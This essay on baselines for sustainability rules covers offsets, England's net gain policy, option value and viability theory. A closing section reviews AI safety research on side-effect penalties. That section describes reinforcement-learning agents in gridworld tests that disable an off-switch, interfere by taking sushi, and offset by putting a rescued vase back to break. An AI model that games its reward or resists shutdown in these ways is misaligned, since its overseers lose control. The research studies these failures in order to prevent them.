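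| Trend elsewhere over eleven years | Hectares left | Against the start | Against no development | Against development without offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 20% | 820 | −180 | +20 | +100 |
| Stable | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | +100 |
| Rises by 20% | 1,180 | +180 | −20 | +100 |

The gains and losses follow the same pattern as in the model. When nature is declining, the developer fails against the starting state but does better than no development, because someone looks after the new habitat while the rest declines. When nature is recovering, the developer passes against the starting state but does worse than no development. A developer judged against the starting state could then clear 100 hectares, create nothing and still pass, since 1,080 hectares would be left. The last column shows a gain in every row, so we can't tell whether nature is declining by comparing offsets with unrestricted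 development.

In the first row, the developer would have to create 280 hectares to keep the region at 1,000. Of these, 180 would make up for a decline that the developer didn't cause, so it seems fairer for the developer to replace the 100 cleared hectares and for taxpayers to pay for the rest. Maron and colleagues similarly accept a projected trend for judging a single project but want a fixed level as the goal for a whole country. If a country has the fixed goal but lets developers assume a decline, more and more of the cost falls on the public.

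Bull and colleagues also modelled the grasslands around Melbourne, where invasive weeds spread even without development. Counting only the land that developers cleared or managed as offsets, they found a net gain after about 20 years. Across the whole landscape, they found a net loss compared with the starting state, although after about 30 years the result was better than it would have been with no development. In their simpler model, how many offsets worked mattered more in the long run than how fast nature was declining. A good baseline is therefore of limited use unless someone checks that developers have done what they promised.

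### Net gain in England

Since 2024, developers in England whose projects aren't exempt have had to leave habitat with a biodiversity value at least 10 per cent higher than the site had before they built. They can't use a projected decline as the baseline. The government's planning guidance, *Biodiversity net gain*, measures biodiversity value in units that combine each habitat's area, type and condition. Developers must maintain the gain for at least 30 years, as Duffus (2025) explains in *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Policy Overview*.

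This baseline would let a landowner bulldoze a meadow and then apply to build on bare earth. The law, *Biodiversity gain in England* (2024), closes this loophole for recent damage. If someone has lowered a site's value since 30 January 2020 without planning permission or a similar consent, the earlier value counts. Hull City Council's *Biodiversity net gain* says there is therefore "nothing to be gained" by clearing land first. Anyone writing a baseline into law could copy this sensible rule by choosing a date before people knew the law was coming.

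Damage done before 2020 still counts as part of the baseline. The National Audit Office's *Implementing statutory biodiversity net gain* (2024) reports that the abundance of 682 species in England fell by 32 per cent on average between 1970 and 2021. If a site's value has fallen by the same proportion, a 10 per cent gain brings it back to only 75 per cent of its 1970 level, and full recovery would need a 47 per cent gain. The comparison is rough because biodiversity units measure habitat, not animals.

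The units also allow a good deal of exchange between habitat area and quality. *Exploring the ecological outcomes of mandatory biodiversity net gain* (zu Ermgassen, Marsh and colleagues, 2021) examined six councils that had adopted similar rules early, with projects covering about 1,000 hectares. Developers promised 20.5 per cent more units but 34 per cent less habitat area. They planned to replace large areas of poor habitat, much of it farmland, with smaller areas of better habitat that would take years to develop. Any gain for wildlife depends on the better habitat appearing, but most of it was to be on the developers' own sites, where councils might be unable to enforce the promises.

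Measuring the baseline was difficult too. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues gave seven grassland experts the survey information from planning applications. The experts agreed with the developers' ecologists on both the type and the condition of the grassland only 31 per cent of the time. Classing a field as one common type of grassland instead of another can double what a developer owes. Using the present state as the baseline avoids forecasts, but developers can still gain by underrating the existing habitat.

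Later evaluations haven't settled whether the policy works. The Royal Society's *Ecological implications of nature offset markets in England* (2025) warns that the new habitats may be smaller, less diverse and in worse condition than the ones they replace. Natural England's *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Evaluation Report* (2026) found that the procedures work but that developers had finished too few projects to show the effect on nature.

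Meanwhile, the government has changed which projects the rule covers:

- From 6 August 2026, new applications for sites of up to 0.2 hectares are exempt unless they harm a priority habitat, as Defra's *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026), a notice from the environment ministry, sets out. So are temporary developments, if the developer restores the land within five years. The ministry also ended an exemption for people who build their own homes.
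- From 2 November 2026, the 10 per cent rule applies to major infrastructure such as power stations, according to the ministry's guidance for those projects, *Biodiversity net gain* (2026).
- In its October 2026 budget, the government announced an exemption for housing on previously developed land of up to 1.5 hectares. RSPB's *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026), from a bird charity that opposes the change, objects that such land can be rich in wildlife. One former oil refinery is home to 3,200 species.

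*New BNG exemptions come into force amid mounting criticism of evidence base* (2026), from CIEEM, the ecologists' professional body, reports that the government's own scrutiny body rated the evidence for the 0.2-hectare exemption "not fit for purpose". According to the RSPB, about 86 per cent of planning applications claimed an exemption in the scheme's first year. Most were presumably for small projects, so the share of habitat affected is probably much lower. Defra points out that councils should still refuse permission on exempt sites for significant harm that the developer can't avoid, reduce or compensate for. But smaller losses there may go uncompensated, and whatever habitat survives becomes the baseline for the next developer.

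### Shifting baselines

In 1995, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described a similar process among scientists, which he called shifting baseline syndrome. As Bull and colleagues summarise it, each generation of conservationists takes the nature it saw in its early years as normal, and so doesn't notice the longer decline. If each generation loses a tenth of the fish it found, each can truthfully report a modest loss, but after seven generations more than half the fish are gone.

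The baseline falls only if a generation leaves less than it inherited, because the next generation then has to pass on only that smaller amount. If the second generation receives 1,000 hectares of forest and leaves 800, the third has to leave only 800. A rule with a fixed date would require the third generation to restore 200 hectares that it didn't destroy, which may seem unfair. But without that requirement, the loss passes to all later generations, who didn't destroy the forest either.

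Pauly wanted fisheries scientists to use old accounts of catches, which they tended to dismiss as anecdotes. Such records help because people rarely miss what they never saw, like the people in Barry's example who are content among plastic trees. A government that wants a fixed baseline should therefore measure the baseline state and publish the results while people who remember it are still alive.

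### A total or an amount per person

A baseline also has to be either a total or an amount per person. Suppose 10,000 people share 1,000 hectares of habitat, a tenth of a hectare each. If the population falls to 8,000, a rule that maintains the amount per person lets them clear 200 hectares. If it grows to 12,500, the same rule requires 1,250 hectares, which may not exist.

Whether a baseline should be per person or a total depends on what people use the stock for. Twice as many children need about twice as many schools, so the baseline for schools should be per person. A fish stock collapses below a certain size however many people live on the coast, so its baseline should be a total. The baseline for carbon dioxide in the air should also be a total. Governments can still share out a fixed total by population, as with Germany's carbon budget.

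For stocks where the amount per person matters, the rule must also specify whether the living should provide for population growth. Barry thought they didn't have to.

### Three tests for a baseline

A drafter can compare the five baselines by asking whether each one rewards pessimistic forecasts, locks in past damage or forbids improvement.

| Baseline | Rewards pessimistic forecasts? | Locks in past damage? | Forbids improvement? |
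|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | No | Yes, all damage before the date | No, but people may use up later gains |
| The state people inherit | No | Yes, and again after each new loss | No, but it can discourage it |
| A projected trend | Yes | Yes, and expected future damage too | No |
| An ecological threshold | No | No | No, but people may run stocks down to it |
| An agreed target | No | Only if the target is low | Only if the target is also a maximum |

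The projected trend does worst on the first two tests. If a threatened species is already declining, keeping to the trend means letting it decline to extinction as projected. Martine Maron, who led both studies of offsets, said that this kind of no net loss "can be a disaster" for such a species (University of Queensland, 2018). Bull and colleagues note that whoever sets the baseline may also have an incentive to overstate or understate the decline, depending on whether they want more offsets or fewer.

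However, only a projected trend has the advantage of separating what a project did from what would have happened anyway. It is also the only one of the five that automatically requires more when nature is recovering.

Any of these baselines can forbid improvement if it is carelessly worded. A rule that a river must stay as it was in 2020 would stop people from cleaning it, whereas a rule that it must be no dirtier than in 2020 would not. Using the inherited state as the baseline can also discourage improvements that the rule allows. If an English farmer lets a field grow into a rich meadow, its baseline rises, and anyone who later builds there has to make up for a greater loss.

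A minimum can also become a maximum. In August 2026, the government used national planning policy to tell English councils not to require gains above 10 per cent in their local plans. After a legal challenge began, it clarified that councils still have the power to aim higher, according to the Lifescape Project's *Lifescape secures significant clarifications from the Government* (2026).

For a whole country, an agreed target at or above the ecological threshold passes all three tests best, although the people who set it must defend it against governments that would rather lower it. A fixed date is next best where nobody can agree on a target or find the threshold.

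Single projects still need a forecast if developers are to get credit for protecting existing habitat. Bull (2026), in *Nature finance*, argues against the growing tendency to exclude offsets from new policies. He seems right that some are worth keeping, since the worst results in the habitat example come from the forecast rather than the idea of compensation. Someone who gains nothing from the project should make that forecast, and officials should check it later against similar land that nobody protected. If that land has lost only 4 per cent after eleven years, not the forecast 20 per cent, the developer still owes the region nearly 80 hectares.

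## Deciding when loss is permanent and later preferences are unknown

A developer who owes a region 80 hectares of meadow can usually create them later, but nobody can bring back a plant species that grew only on the cleared land. The two losses are equal under a baseline measured in hectares. The difference matters because people keep learning what they have lost, and they can act on what they learn only if the loss is reversible.

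The American economist John Krutilla anticipated the theory that deals with this difference. According to Resources for the Future's *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50*, most economists remember his 1967 article for its list of reasons to value nature, including keeping the option of enjoying a place later. Krutilla also saw that inventors keep finding substitutes for timber and ore but can't produce another Grand Canyon, so the value lost when such a place is destroyed tends to grow over time. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how to calculate the value of keeping such an option, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value.

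### What waiting is worth

Suppose a government can develop a valley now, which yields 10 at once and 40 later. If it preserves the valley, the land will later prove to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, depending on whether a plant there contains a useful drug. Once developed, the valley can't be restored.

If the government must commit today, development is worth 10 + 40 = 50. Preservation is worth half of 100, which is also 50, so the government has no reason to prefer either.

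Now suppose it can leave the valley alone, learn what the plant is worth and then choose.

1. If the valley proves to be worth 100, the government keeps it.
2. If the valley proves to be worth nothing, the government develops it then and still gets the later 40.
3. Preserving the valley for now is therefore worth half of 100 plus half of 40, which is 70.

The extra 20 is the value of keeping the option. Writing V for what the preserved valley turns out to be worth, D for the later gain from development and E for an average over the possible outcomes, it is

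E[max(V, D)] − max(E[V], E[D]) = 70 − 50 = 20

This value can never be negative, because people who learn something can still do what they would have done anyway. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk, since the government in the example cares only about averages. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the formula matches the one for an investor's option to postpone building a factory. He admitted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had replaced the uncertain benefit with its average. In the valley example, that method gives 50 and leaves out the value of waiting.

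If the government could restore the valley for free, it should develop at once. It would collect the 10 now and later have the same choice between 100 and 40 as if it had waited, so development would be worth 80. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, notes many degrees of irreversibility between free restoration and permanent loss. A cleared forest may grow back, for instance, but with different species. The table adds a cost of restoring the valley to its original state.

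| Cost of restoring the valley | Value of developing now | Value of preserving, learning and choosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 70 |
| 20 | 70 | 70 |
| 40 | 60 | 70 |
| 60 or more | 50 | 70 |

The government should wait if restoring the valley would cost more than 20. If restoration would cost more than 60, the government would never do it, even if the plant proved valuable, so the loss would be permanent in practice although engineers could reverse it.

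The OECD also warns against adding quasi-option value to nature's other benefits, such as timber and tourism, because it is what people gain by deciding in the right order. A government that compares 70 with 50 has already counted the difference of 20, and adding it again would count it twice.

### When the extra value disappears

The extra 20 vanishes if the government will learn nothing new. It would later face the same choice it faces today, between a certain 40 and an average of 50, and it would keep the valley and get 50 on average. The extra 20 also vanishes if the news can't change the decision. For example, if the valley were worth at least 45 even without the drug, the government would keep it whatever it learned about the plant.

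It also vanishes if waiting is irreversible. If the only company able to develop the valley will leave tonight and never return, preserving the valley is also a permanent commitment and is again worth only 50.

In climate policy, both acting and waiting may cause permanent losses. Money spent on the wrong power stations can't be recovered, so people sometimes argue for postponing emission cuts until the science improves. But the OECD points out that the warming that builds up during the delay may be irreversible too. A government has to compare the two losses, and the value of waiting for information doesn't automatically favour either choice.

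Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning. This assumption fits a drug that chemists can test in a laboratory, but not an ore deposit that geologists can assess only by drilling. If people learn only by developing land, leaving a valley untouched gives them no information, and developing a small part of it as a trial may be the best way to get it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the theory's conclusions need changing when such partial development is possible.

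Because the living don't know what later people will want, Solow concluded that they should leave a general capacity. *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation* (Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal, 1998) shows that this uncertainty may be no reason to save more of a resource like oil, which people value only when they use it. Suppose two generations share 100 barrels, and the best plan gives each of them 50. Now suppose the later generation is equally likely to want oil 50% more or 50% less than expected. On average it wants oil as much as before, so 50 each is still best. The later generation will burn its 50 barrels whatever its tastes turn out to be.

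A forest is different because people value it standing as well as cut. For such assets, Beltratti and colleagues found that uncertain tastes can either raise or lower the amount worth preserving for ever, depending on the likelihood and size of the possible changes. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that uncertain preferences can be a powerful motive for conservation, and that under certain conditions they have the same effect as a lower discount rate. Both results can be right, but a drafter can't justify a stricter rule just by saying that tastes may change.

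There are few empirical estimates of quasi-option value. The OECD describes a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and others, who found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. The effect was much larger in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. The compensation they implicitly wanted for deciding at once, instead of a year later with better information, was more than 75 per cent of what they would pay on average. The sample is small, but the result illustrates that people also value the option of keeping their money, which can be a reason to delay conservation.

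### Three ways to measure options

The valley calculation requires someone to supply the forest's two possible values, 100 and nothing, and the equal chance of each. A rule against reducing people's options requires at least a way to tell whether they have more options or fewer. Suppose later people can use a valley as an old forest, a wheat farm or a barley farm. The forest will again prove to be worth either 100 or nothing, while the wheat farm is worth 40 and the barley farm 39.

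| Measure | All three options | Without the forest | Without barley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Average value of the best option | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Diversity | 11 | 1 | 10 |

Counting is the simplest method, and it has a surprisingly good argument behind it. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three conditions for saying that one set of options offers more freedom than another:

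- All sets with only one option offer the same freedom, since none of them leaves any choice.
- Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that anyone who accepts all three conditions must rank sets by the number of options in them. But then losing the forest is no worse than losing barley, and a planner could make up for the forest by allowing rye. The last condition is the one to give up. Someone who can travel only by train has as little choice as someone who can travel only by blue car, but if each also gets a red car, the person with the train seems freer, because the other can choose only between colours of car. Amartya Sen also objected that, if we count options, a choice among three dreadful lives offers as much freedom as a choice among three excellent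 ones.

Weighting options by value avoids both problems. The measure in the table is the average value of the best option, which is 70 for the full set, as in the valley example. Adding the values of all three options would overstate what the set is worth, because people can use the valley for only one of them. But barley adds nothing on this measure, because wheat is always slightly better. A planner could remove every option except the predicted favourites without recording a loss, and later generations would regret it if an unforeseen disease destroyed the wheat. The prediction also depends on later generations' tastes, which nobody knows.

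Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, find a related difficulty in the philosopher Toby Ord's proposal that humanity first make itself safe and then take a long period of reflection to decide what to aim for. They reply that people presumably want to keep open only morally valuable futures, so humanity must make some moral judgements before the reflection begins.

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, proposed in 1992 to measure how different the options are from one another. The calculation starts with one option and adds the others one at a time. Each added option contributes its distance from the nearest one already in the set, and the set's diversity is the largest total that any order gives. If wheat and barley are 1 apart and the forest is 10 away from each of them, the diversity of the three is 11. Losing barley lowers the diversity by 1, and losing the forest lowers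 it by 10.

This protects the forest without anyone having to guess its price. But someone has to decide what "distance" means. Biologists can compare the DNA of two species, but there is no such test for two ways of life. The measure also doesn't account for whether an option is any good. A lake of toxic waste is very unlike a forest or a farm, so adding one would increase the valley's measured diversity.

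In 1998 Weitzman combined diversity with value in a formula for deciding which species to save first:

priority = (distinctiveness + usefulness) × gain in the chance of survival / cost

This would give the toxic lake a low priority if its usefulness is negative enough. However, adding distinctiveness to usefulness requires a common unit, so we would again have to decide how to value each option. Diversity still seems the best of the three measures when later preferences are unknown, provided that someone first removes the options no one could want.

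### Protecting the ability to go on choosing

A drafter can use the viability approach without measuring options. The drafter lists the constraints that people must always be able to satisfy, such as a minimum catch of fish, and then works out which states of the world allow this. The approach comes from the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, and economists have applied it to fisheries and exhaustible resources.

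Let x be the state of the world, u what people do in a given year, and f the process that turns one year's state into the next:

next year's x = f(x, u)

A state is viable if at least one sequence of actions starting from it satisfies every constraint in every future year. The viability kernel is the set of all viable states.

If the villagers need to catch at least 3 every year from the imaginary fish stock that regrows by N × (4 − N) a year, the stock must be at least 1, as before. The bay can hold at most 4, so the kernel is every stock from 1 to 4. A stock of 0.8 is outside the kernel, but the villagers could still catch 3 a year until the stock became too small to supply it.

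The approach doesn't fix the stock at any particular level. With a stock of 2, the villagers may catch anything from 3 to 5. If they catch 5, the stock falls to 1, which is still within the kernel, but their only option from then on is to catch exactly 3 every year. If disease then cuts the stock to 0.8, they can return to the kernel by catching no more than 2.36 for one year, so someone also has to decide whether a brief breach of the constraint is acceptable.

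This flexibility is an advantage over a rule that preserves a given state. Castle, Berrens and Polasky (1996), in *The Economics of Sustainability*, argued that sustainability shouldn't mean stability, because human and natural history consists of change and adjustment. They also thought nobody can know now how well machines will replace nature in the distant future, so policy should concentrate on avoiding mistakes that would be expensive to reverse. The safe minimum standard is based on the same idea.

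The viability approach also reveals the overconsumption that market prices did not show in the Hartwick model, where a country consumed 6 a year but could sustain only 3. If consumption must never fall below 3, the country leaves the viability kernel on the first day. If the minimum is 2, it can consume 6 for about five years before it reaches the kernel's edge. Economists can calculate this from the quantities of capital and resource, without using prices, but they need to know how much of the resource is in the ground.

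The five years also show the main weakness of the approach, which is that one generation may use up all the slack. Floors for critical natural capital share this weakness. To leave later people real choices, the rules must therefore keep the current generation some distance inside the kernel. The constraints are also today's guess about what later people will need. If a village's constraints protect its catch but omit the seabirds that eat the same fish, it could meet them indefinitely and still lose all the birds.

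### A sustainable trajectory

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people should aim for a sustainable trajectory, which may pass through unsustainable states. He compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on its launch pad or coast through space for a long time, but between the two it burns fuel that will soon run out. The crew could slow the engines until the rocket hovers, but it would eventually crash. The better plan is to burn fuel faster and get into space.

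This is compatible with the viability approach. If the constraint is that the rocket must never crash, it is viable in mid-air as long as it has enough fuel to reach space. Similarly, a country that mines a lot of copper to build wind farms couldn't keep mining at that rate forever, but it may only need to for a few decades.

Bostrom also argued that people may not yet know what a very good future would be like, so they should preserve and improve their ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer towards it. Above all, he thought they should avoid an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential.

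It is hard to check whether anyone is on such a trajectory. Friederich and Symons (2022), in *Operationalising sustainability?*, argue that every definition of sustainability has one of two problems. If it requires preserving a stock of capital, officials can measure the stock but have no reason to assume that preserving it will give later people the best lives they could expect. If it depends on where a policy leads, officials have no replicable way to test it. Friederich and Symons would settle for narrow measures, such as a product's greenhouse gas emissions from manufacture to disposal.

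A more serious objection is that pursuing a distant destination can justify taking risks now. Cremer and Kemp raise it against Bostrom's destination, technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that people could achieve. They cite estimates that natural hazards have at most about a 0.05 per cent chance of ending humanity in a century, while Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, mostly because of technology. One would expect people who believe this to consider stopping the most dangerous work. But Bostrom also counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, so stopping for good isn't safe on his account.

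Bostrom can answer that his rule is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, so it forbids reckless haste and may well favour delay. This answer works for most choices, but not for one that Cremer and Kemp raise. Suppose people could live fairly and securely for a billion years without much new technology, or take a 10 per cent risk of extinction to reach technological maturity. Bostrom's rule favours the gamble because he classes the secure billion years as an existential catastrophe. Most people would probably choose the billion years. Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a rocket that can't land makes the gamble look unavoidable, but societies can sometimes stop pursuing a technology. Cremer and Kemp give the example of weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War. Governments agreed in 1976 to ban its hostile use, and research seems to have declined.

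This objection is to the destination and the weight Bostrom gives it, so someone could keep the idea of a trajectory and choose a different goal. Chichilnisky proposed a limit on such weights in *What Is Sustainable Development?* (1997), requiring that neither the present nor the distant future dictate a society's choices regardless of what happens to the other. She wasn't writing about Bostrom, and his rule doesn't formally break hers, but it comes close in practice if the people who might live later are numerous enough to outweigh everyone alive.

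Concern only for people alive today can also lead someone to accept large risks. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom describes a later argument of this kind, by Bostrom, for developing superintelligent AI early. Under some of its assumptions, the best choice is to launch immediately even if the chance of doom is 95 per cent.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) criticises Bostrom's rule for ignoring permanent losses that fall short of catastrophe. Suppose a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but would make every later century 5 per cent worse by making it more authoritarian and less diverse. If a free future is worth 100 and extinction 0, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Bostrom's rule still favours the world government because it lowers the risk of catastrophe.

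*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests writing major treaties so that they lapse unless governments renew them. This suits a treaty about a world government, because it lets later people change their minds. But it would be a bad way to protect a species, since a single failure to renew could lead to a permanent loss.

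## What AI agents have been built to keep intact

AI researchers study permanent loss on a much smaller scale. In a common example, a robot has to cross a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Its designers train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. They reward it for arriving quickly and don't think to mention the vase, so the robot breaks it. Adding a rule about vases wouldn't solve this side-effect problem, because the next room will contain something else the designers forgot.

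A ban on all irreversible actions would save the vase, but it would also stop a robot from making an omelette, since nobody can unbreak an egg. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use these two examples to argue for a penalty instead of a ban:

total reward = task reward − β × d(present state, baseline state)

A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. The function d measures how far the present state deviates from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that deviation counts. Suppose the penalty for breaking something is 5. The robot walks round the vase because the lost time reduces its reward by only 1. It still breaks the eggs because the omelette adds 50.

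A designer writing such a penalty has to choose a baseline and a way to measure deviation from it. Anyone writing a sustainability rule makes the same two choices when setting the reference level and deciding which losses count.

### Measuring what an agent has closed off

The simplest measure is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. If it can't, it receives the maximum penalty, whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. An agent that must break one thing for its task therefore receives no added penalty for breaking others. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a box that blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside, where it can. After either push, the agent can't restore the exact starting position, so both receive the same penalty. The agent took the shorter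 route and pushed the box into the corner.

Their alternative, relative reachability, covers every possible state. Let R(x, s) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there, and it falls as the number of steps grows. If x is the present state, b the baseline and |S| the number of states, then

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0)

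The agent pays for the average loss of reachability, and a state that has become easier to reach counts as zero.

Suppose a room holds ten vases and we ignore distance, so that R is either 1 or 0. Each vase can be intact or broken, which gives 1,024 combinations, and at the start the robot can bring about any of them. Breaking one vase puts half of the combinations out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, and each further vase adds half as much as the one before, so the tenth adds only about 0.001. The penalty is larger for several broken vases than for one, but breaking the last vase barely increases it, whereas in Figge's example of the crops, variety was worth most when little of it was left. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which could correct this if someone supplied the weights.

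Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. For each goal i, the agent estimates Qᵢ(a), the most reward it could still collect for that goal after taking action a. It then compares this with doing nothing:

penalty(a) = |Q₁(a) − Q₁(nothing)| + … + |Qₙ(a) − Qₙ(nothing)|

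total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(a) / scale

The scale is usually the sum of the Q values after doing nothing, and λ has the same role as β. Turner and colleagues assume that designers will sometimes specify the wrong task and correct it later, but a correction doesn't help if the robot has already wrecked the factory's equipment. A robot that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one. Weiss's case for conserving options also starts from not knowing what people will later want. Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals can be random, and five were enough in the test with a crate.

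### Strong between options, weak towards the task

The original work doesn't make the comparison with sustainability, but it follows from the formulas. Suppose a robot rearranges a workshop, and we score how well it could still pursue three auxiliary goals.

| Goal | If it does nothing | If it rearranges the workshop | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Painting | 5 | 5 | 0 |
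| Moving crates | 5 | 17 | +12 |

A signed sum gives +2, which a designer would record as a small improvement. This is weak sustainability, because the gain in crate-moving makes up for the lost flowers. Relative reachability counts only losses, so its penalty would be 10. Attainable utility preservation adds up all changes regardless of sign, so its penalty is 22. Neither of these two penalties lets a gain cancel a loss, so both resemble strong sustainability.

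Krakovna and colleagues rejected a single total for much the same reason as Ekins. They considered penalising any fall in an agent's empowerment, a measure of how much control it has over its surroundings. But an agent could destroy one option and open another, leaving its empowerment unchanged, and it would not be penalised for the loss.

The resemblance is limited because a large enough task reward can still outweigh any loss of options. If making the omelette earned enough reward, the robot would break every vase in the house to do it. Gaining new options can't make up for losing others, but task reward can, and β sets how much reward that takes. A strict version of strong sustainability would set a minimum that no amount of reward could override. Relative reachability also has no list of critical states, so unless someone adds weights, a state with a crumb under the table counts as much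 as any other.

No one in the sustainability debate would penalise gains, such as a country planting trees. Turner and colleagues do so to discourage an agent from preventing its own shutdown. Suppose engineers are about to switch the agent off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch raises all its Q values. A penalty on all changes discourages this, but a penalty on losses alone doesn't. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising all changes also penalises the agent for changes that people would welcome.

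### Three baselines and their incentives

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began, like a fixed date in an environmental treaty. It works if only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues tried it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten, nobody can bring the sushi back, so the agent is penalized for a loss it didn't cause. Under both relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent avoided the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

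The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start, which is close to a projected trend. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. In another test, a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt, and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase is a deviation, and most of the measures tested penalize the agent for it at every step. Under those measures, the agent got the highest return by lifting the vase off, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Unlike a biodiversity offset, which is supposed to repair damage, it undoes the good the agent was meant to do.

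At each step, the stepwise inaction baseline compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing instead. The agent receives one penalty for lifting the vase and has no reason to put it back. It also leaves the sushi alone. But some effects take time. A vase the agent has just placed on a moving belt is still intact, so the designer has to simulate what would follow from each choice and compare the two futures.

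Resetting the baseline makes earlier damage part of it, and a rule that each generation must pass on what it inherited has the same weakness.

### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues ran their tests in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, in which the agent can move in four directions or stay put for up to 20 steps. Each of the five tests offers one kind of bad behaviour:

- pushing a crate into a corner for good
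- bumping into a person
- disabling an off-switch
- rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt
- stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The agents had 30 random auxiliary goals and no instructions about crates, people or vases.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
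| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The same, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The same, stepwise, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The same, stepwise, unable to simulate ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Only the full version passed all five tests. Turner and colleagues attribute this to its design choices, and they expect that relative reachability would also pass if it used a stepwise baseline and penalised gains. The table supports them, since each change to the full version brought back a failure that the theory predicts. But the tests check for failures researchers already knew about. Krakovna and colleagues describe avoiding such failures as a "bare minimum" and don't claim to have solved the problem.

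When the weight λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 but ended the episode. The agent could then pursue none of its auxiliary goals, and the penalty for that was λ.

### A vase behind an open door

The stepwise baseline looked best in 2019, but *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a flaw in it. In its example, an agent has to leave a house to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase.

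1. The agent opens the door. The simulated future now contains a broken vase, so it pays a penalty.
2. It is now outside, next to an open door. If it does nothing from here, the vase breaks.
3. The broken vase has become the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door, and it walks off to the shop.

The agent receives the same penalty whether or not it closes the door. The inaction baseline instead assumes that the agent did nothing from the start, in which case the vase would have survived, so the agent has a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended returning to that baseline, even though it had led an agent to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

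An agent can undo what it did by closing the door or by putting the vase back. But saving the vase was the task, while opening the door was only a step towards the shop. One proposal is to leave this distinction to the task reward. If the agent earns a reward for every moment the vase is intact, and not just for lifting it, it has no reason to put it back. This seems reasonable, but it requires designers to describe the task more carefully, and the penalty for side effects was supposed to make up for careless descriptions.

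Their own method, the future-task method, rewards an agent for staying able to do other jobs later. Each possible job is to reach some particular state. On its own this leads to interference, because the agent can do more jobs involving sushi if it takes the sushi from the customer. They therefore added an imaginary second agent, which starts the job from the baseline state. If the real agent would need n steps and the imaginary one m steps, the reward for that job is

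γ^max(n, m)

where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.9 and m at 5, the real agent gets 0.59 if it needs five steps or fewer, 0.35 if it needs ten, and nothing if it can no longer do the job. It gets no extra credit for becoming faster than the baseline. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the imaginary agent can never do the job, and taking the sushi earns the real one nothing. In worlds without chance events, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues proved that it never rewards interference there.

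It also worked in their gridworlds, causing no interference or side effects wherever they could calculate the reward exactly. But the exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with only three boxes. When a neural network estimated the reward instead, the agent caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three without a penalty.

None of these papers settles what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues had already given the example in 2018 of an agent driving on a winding road. If doing nothing means letting go of the wheel, the stepwise baseline is always a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Australian developers benefited in a similar way from pessimistic forecasts.

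### Whose options does the agent keep?

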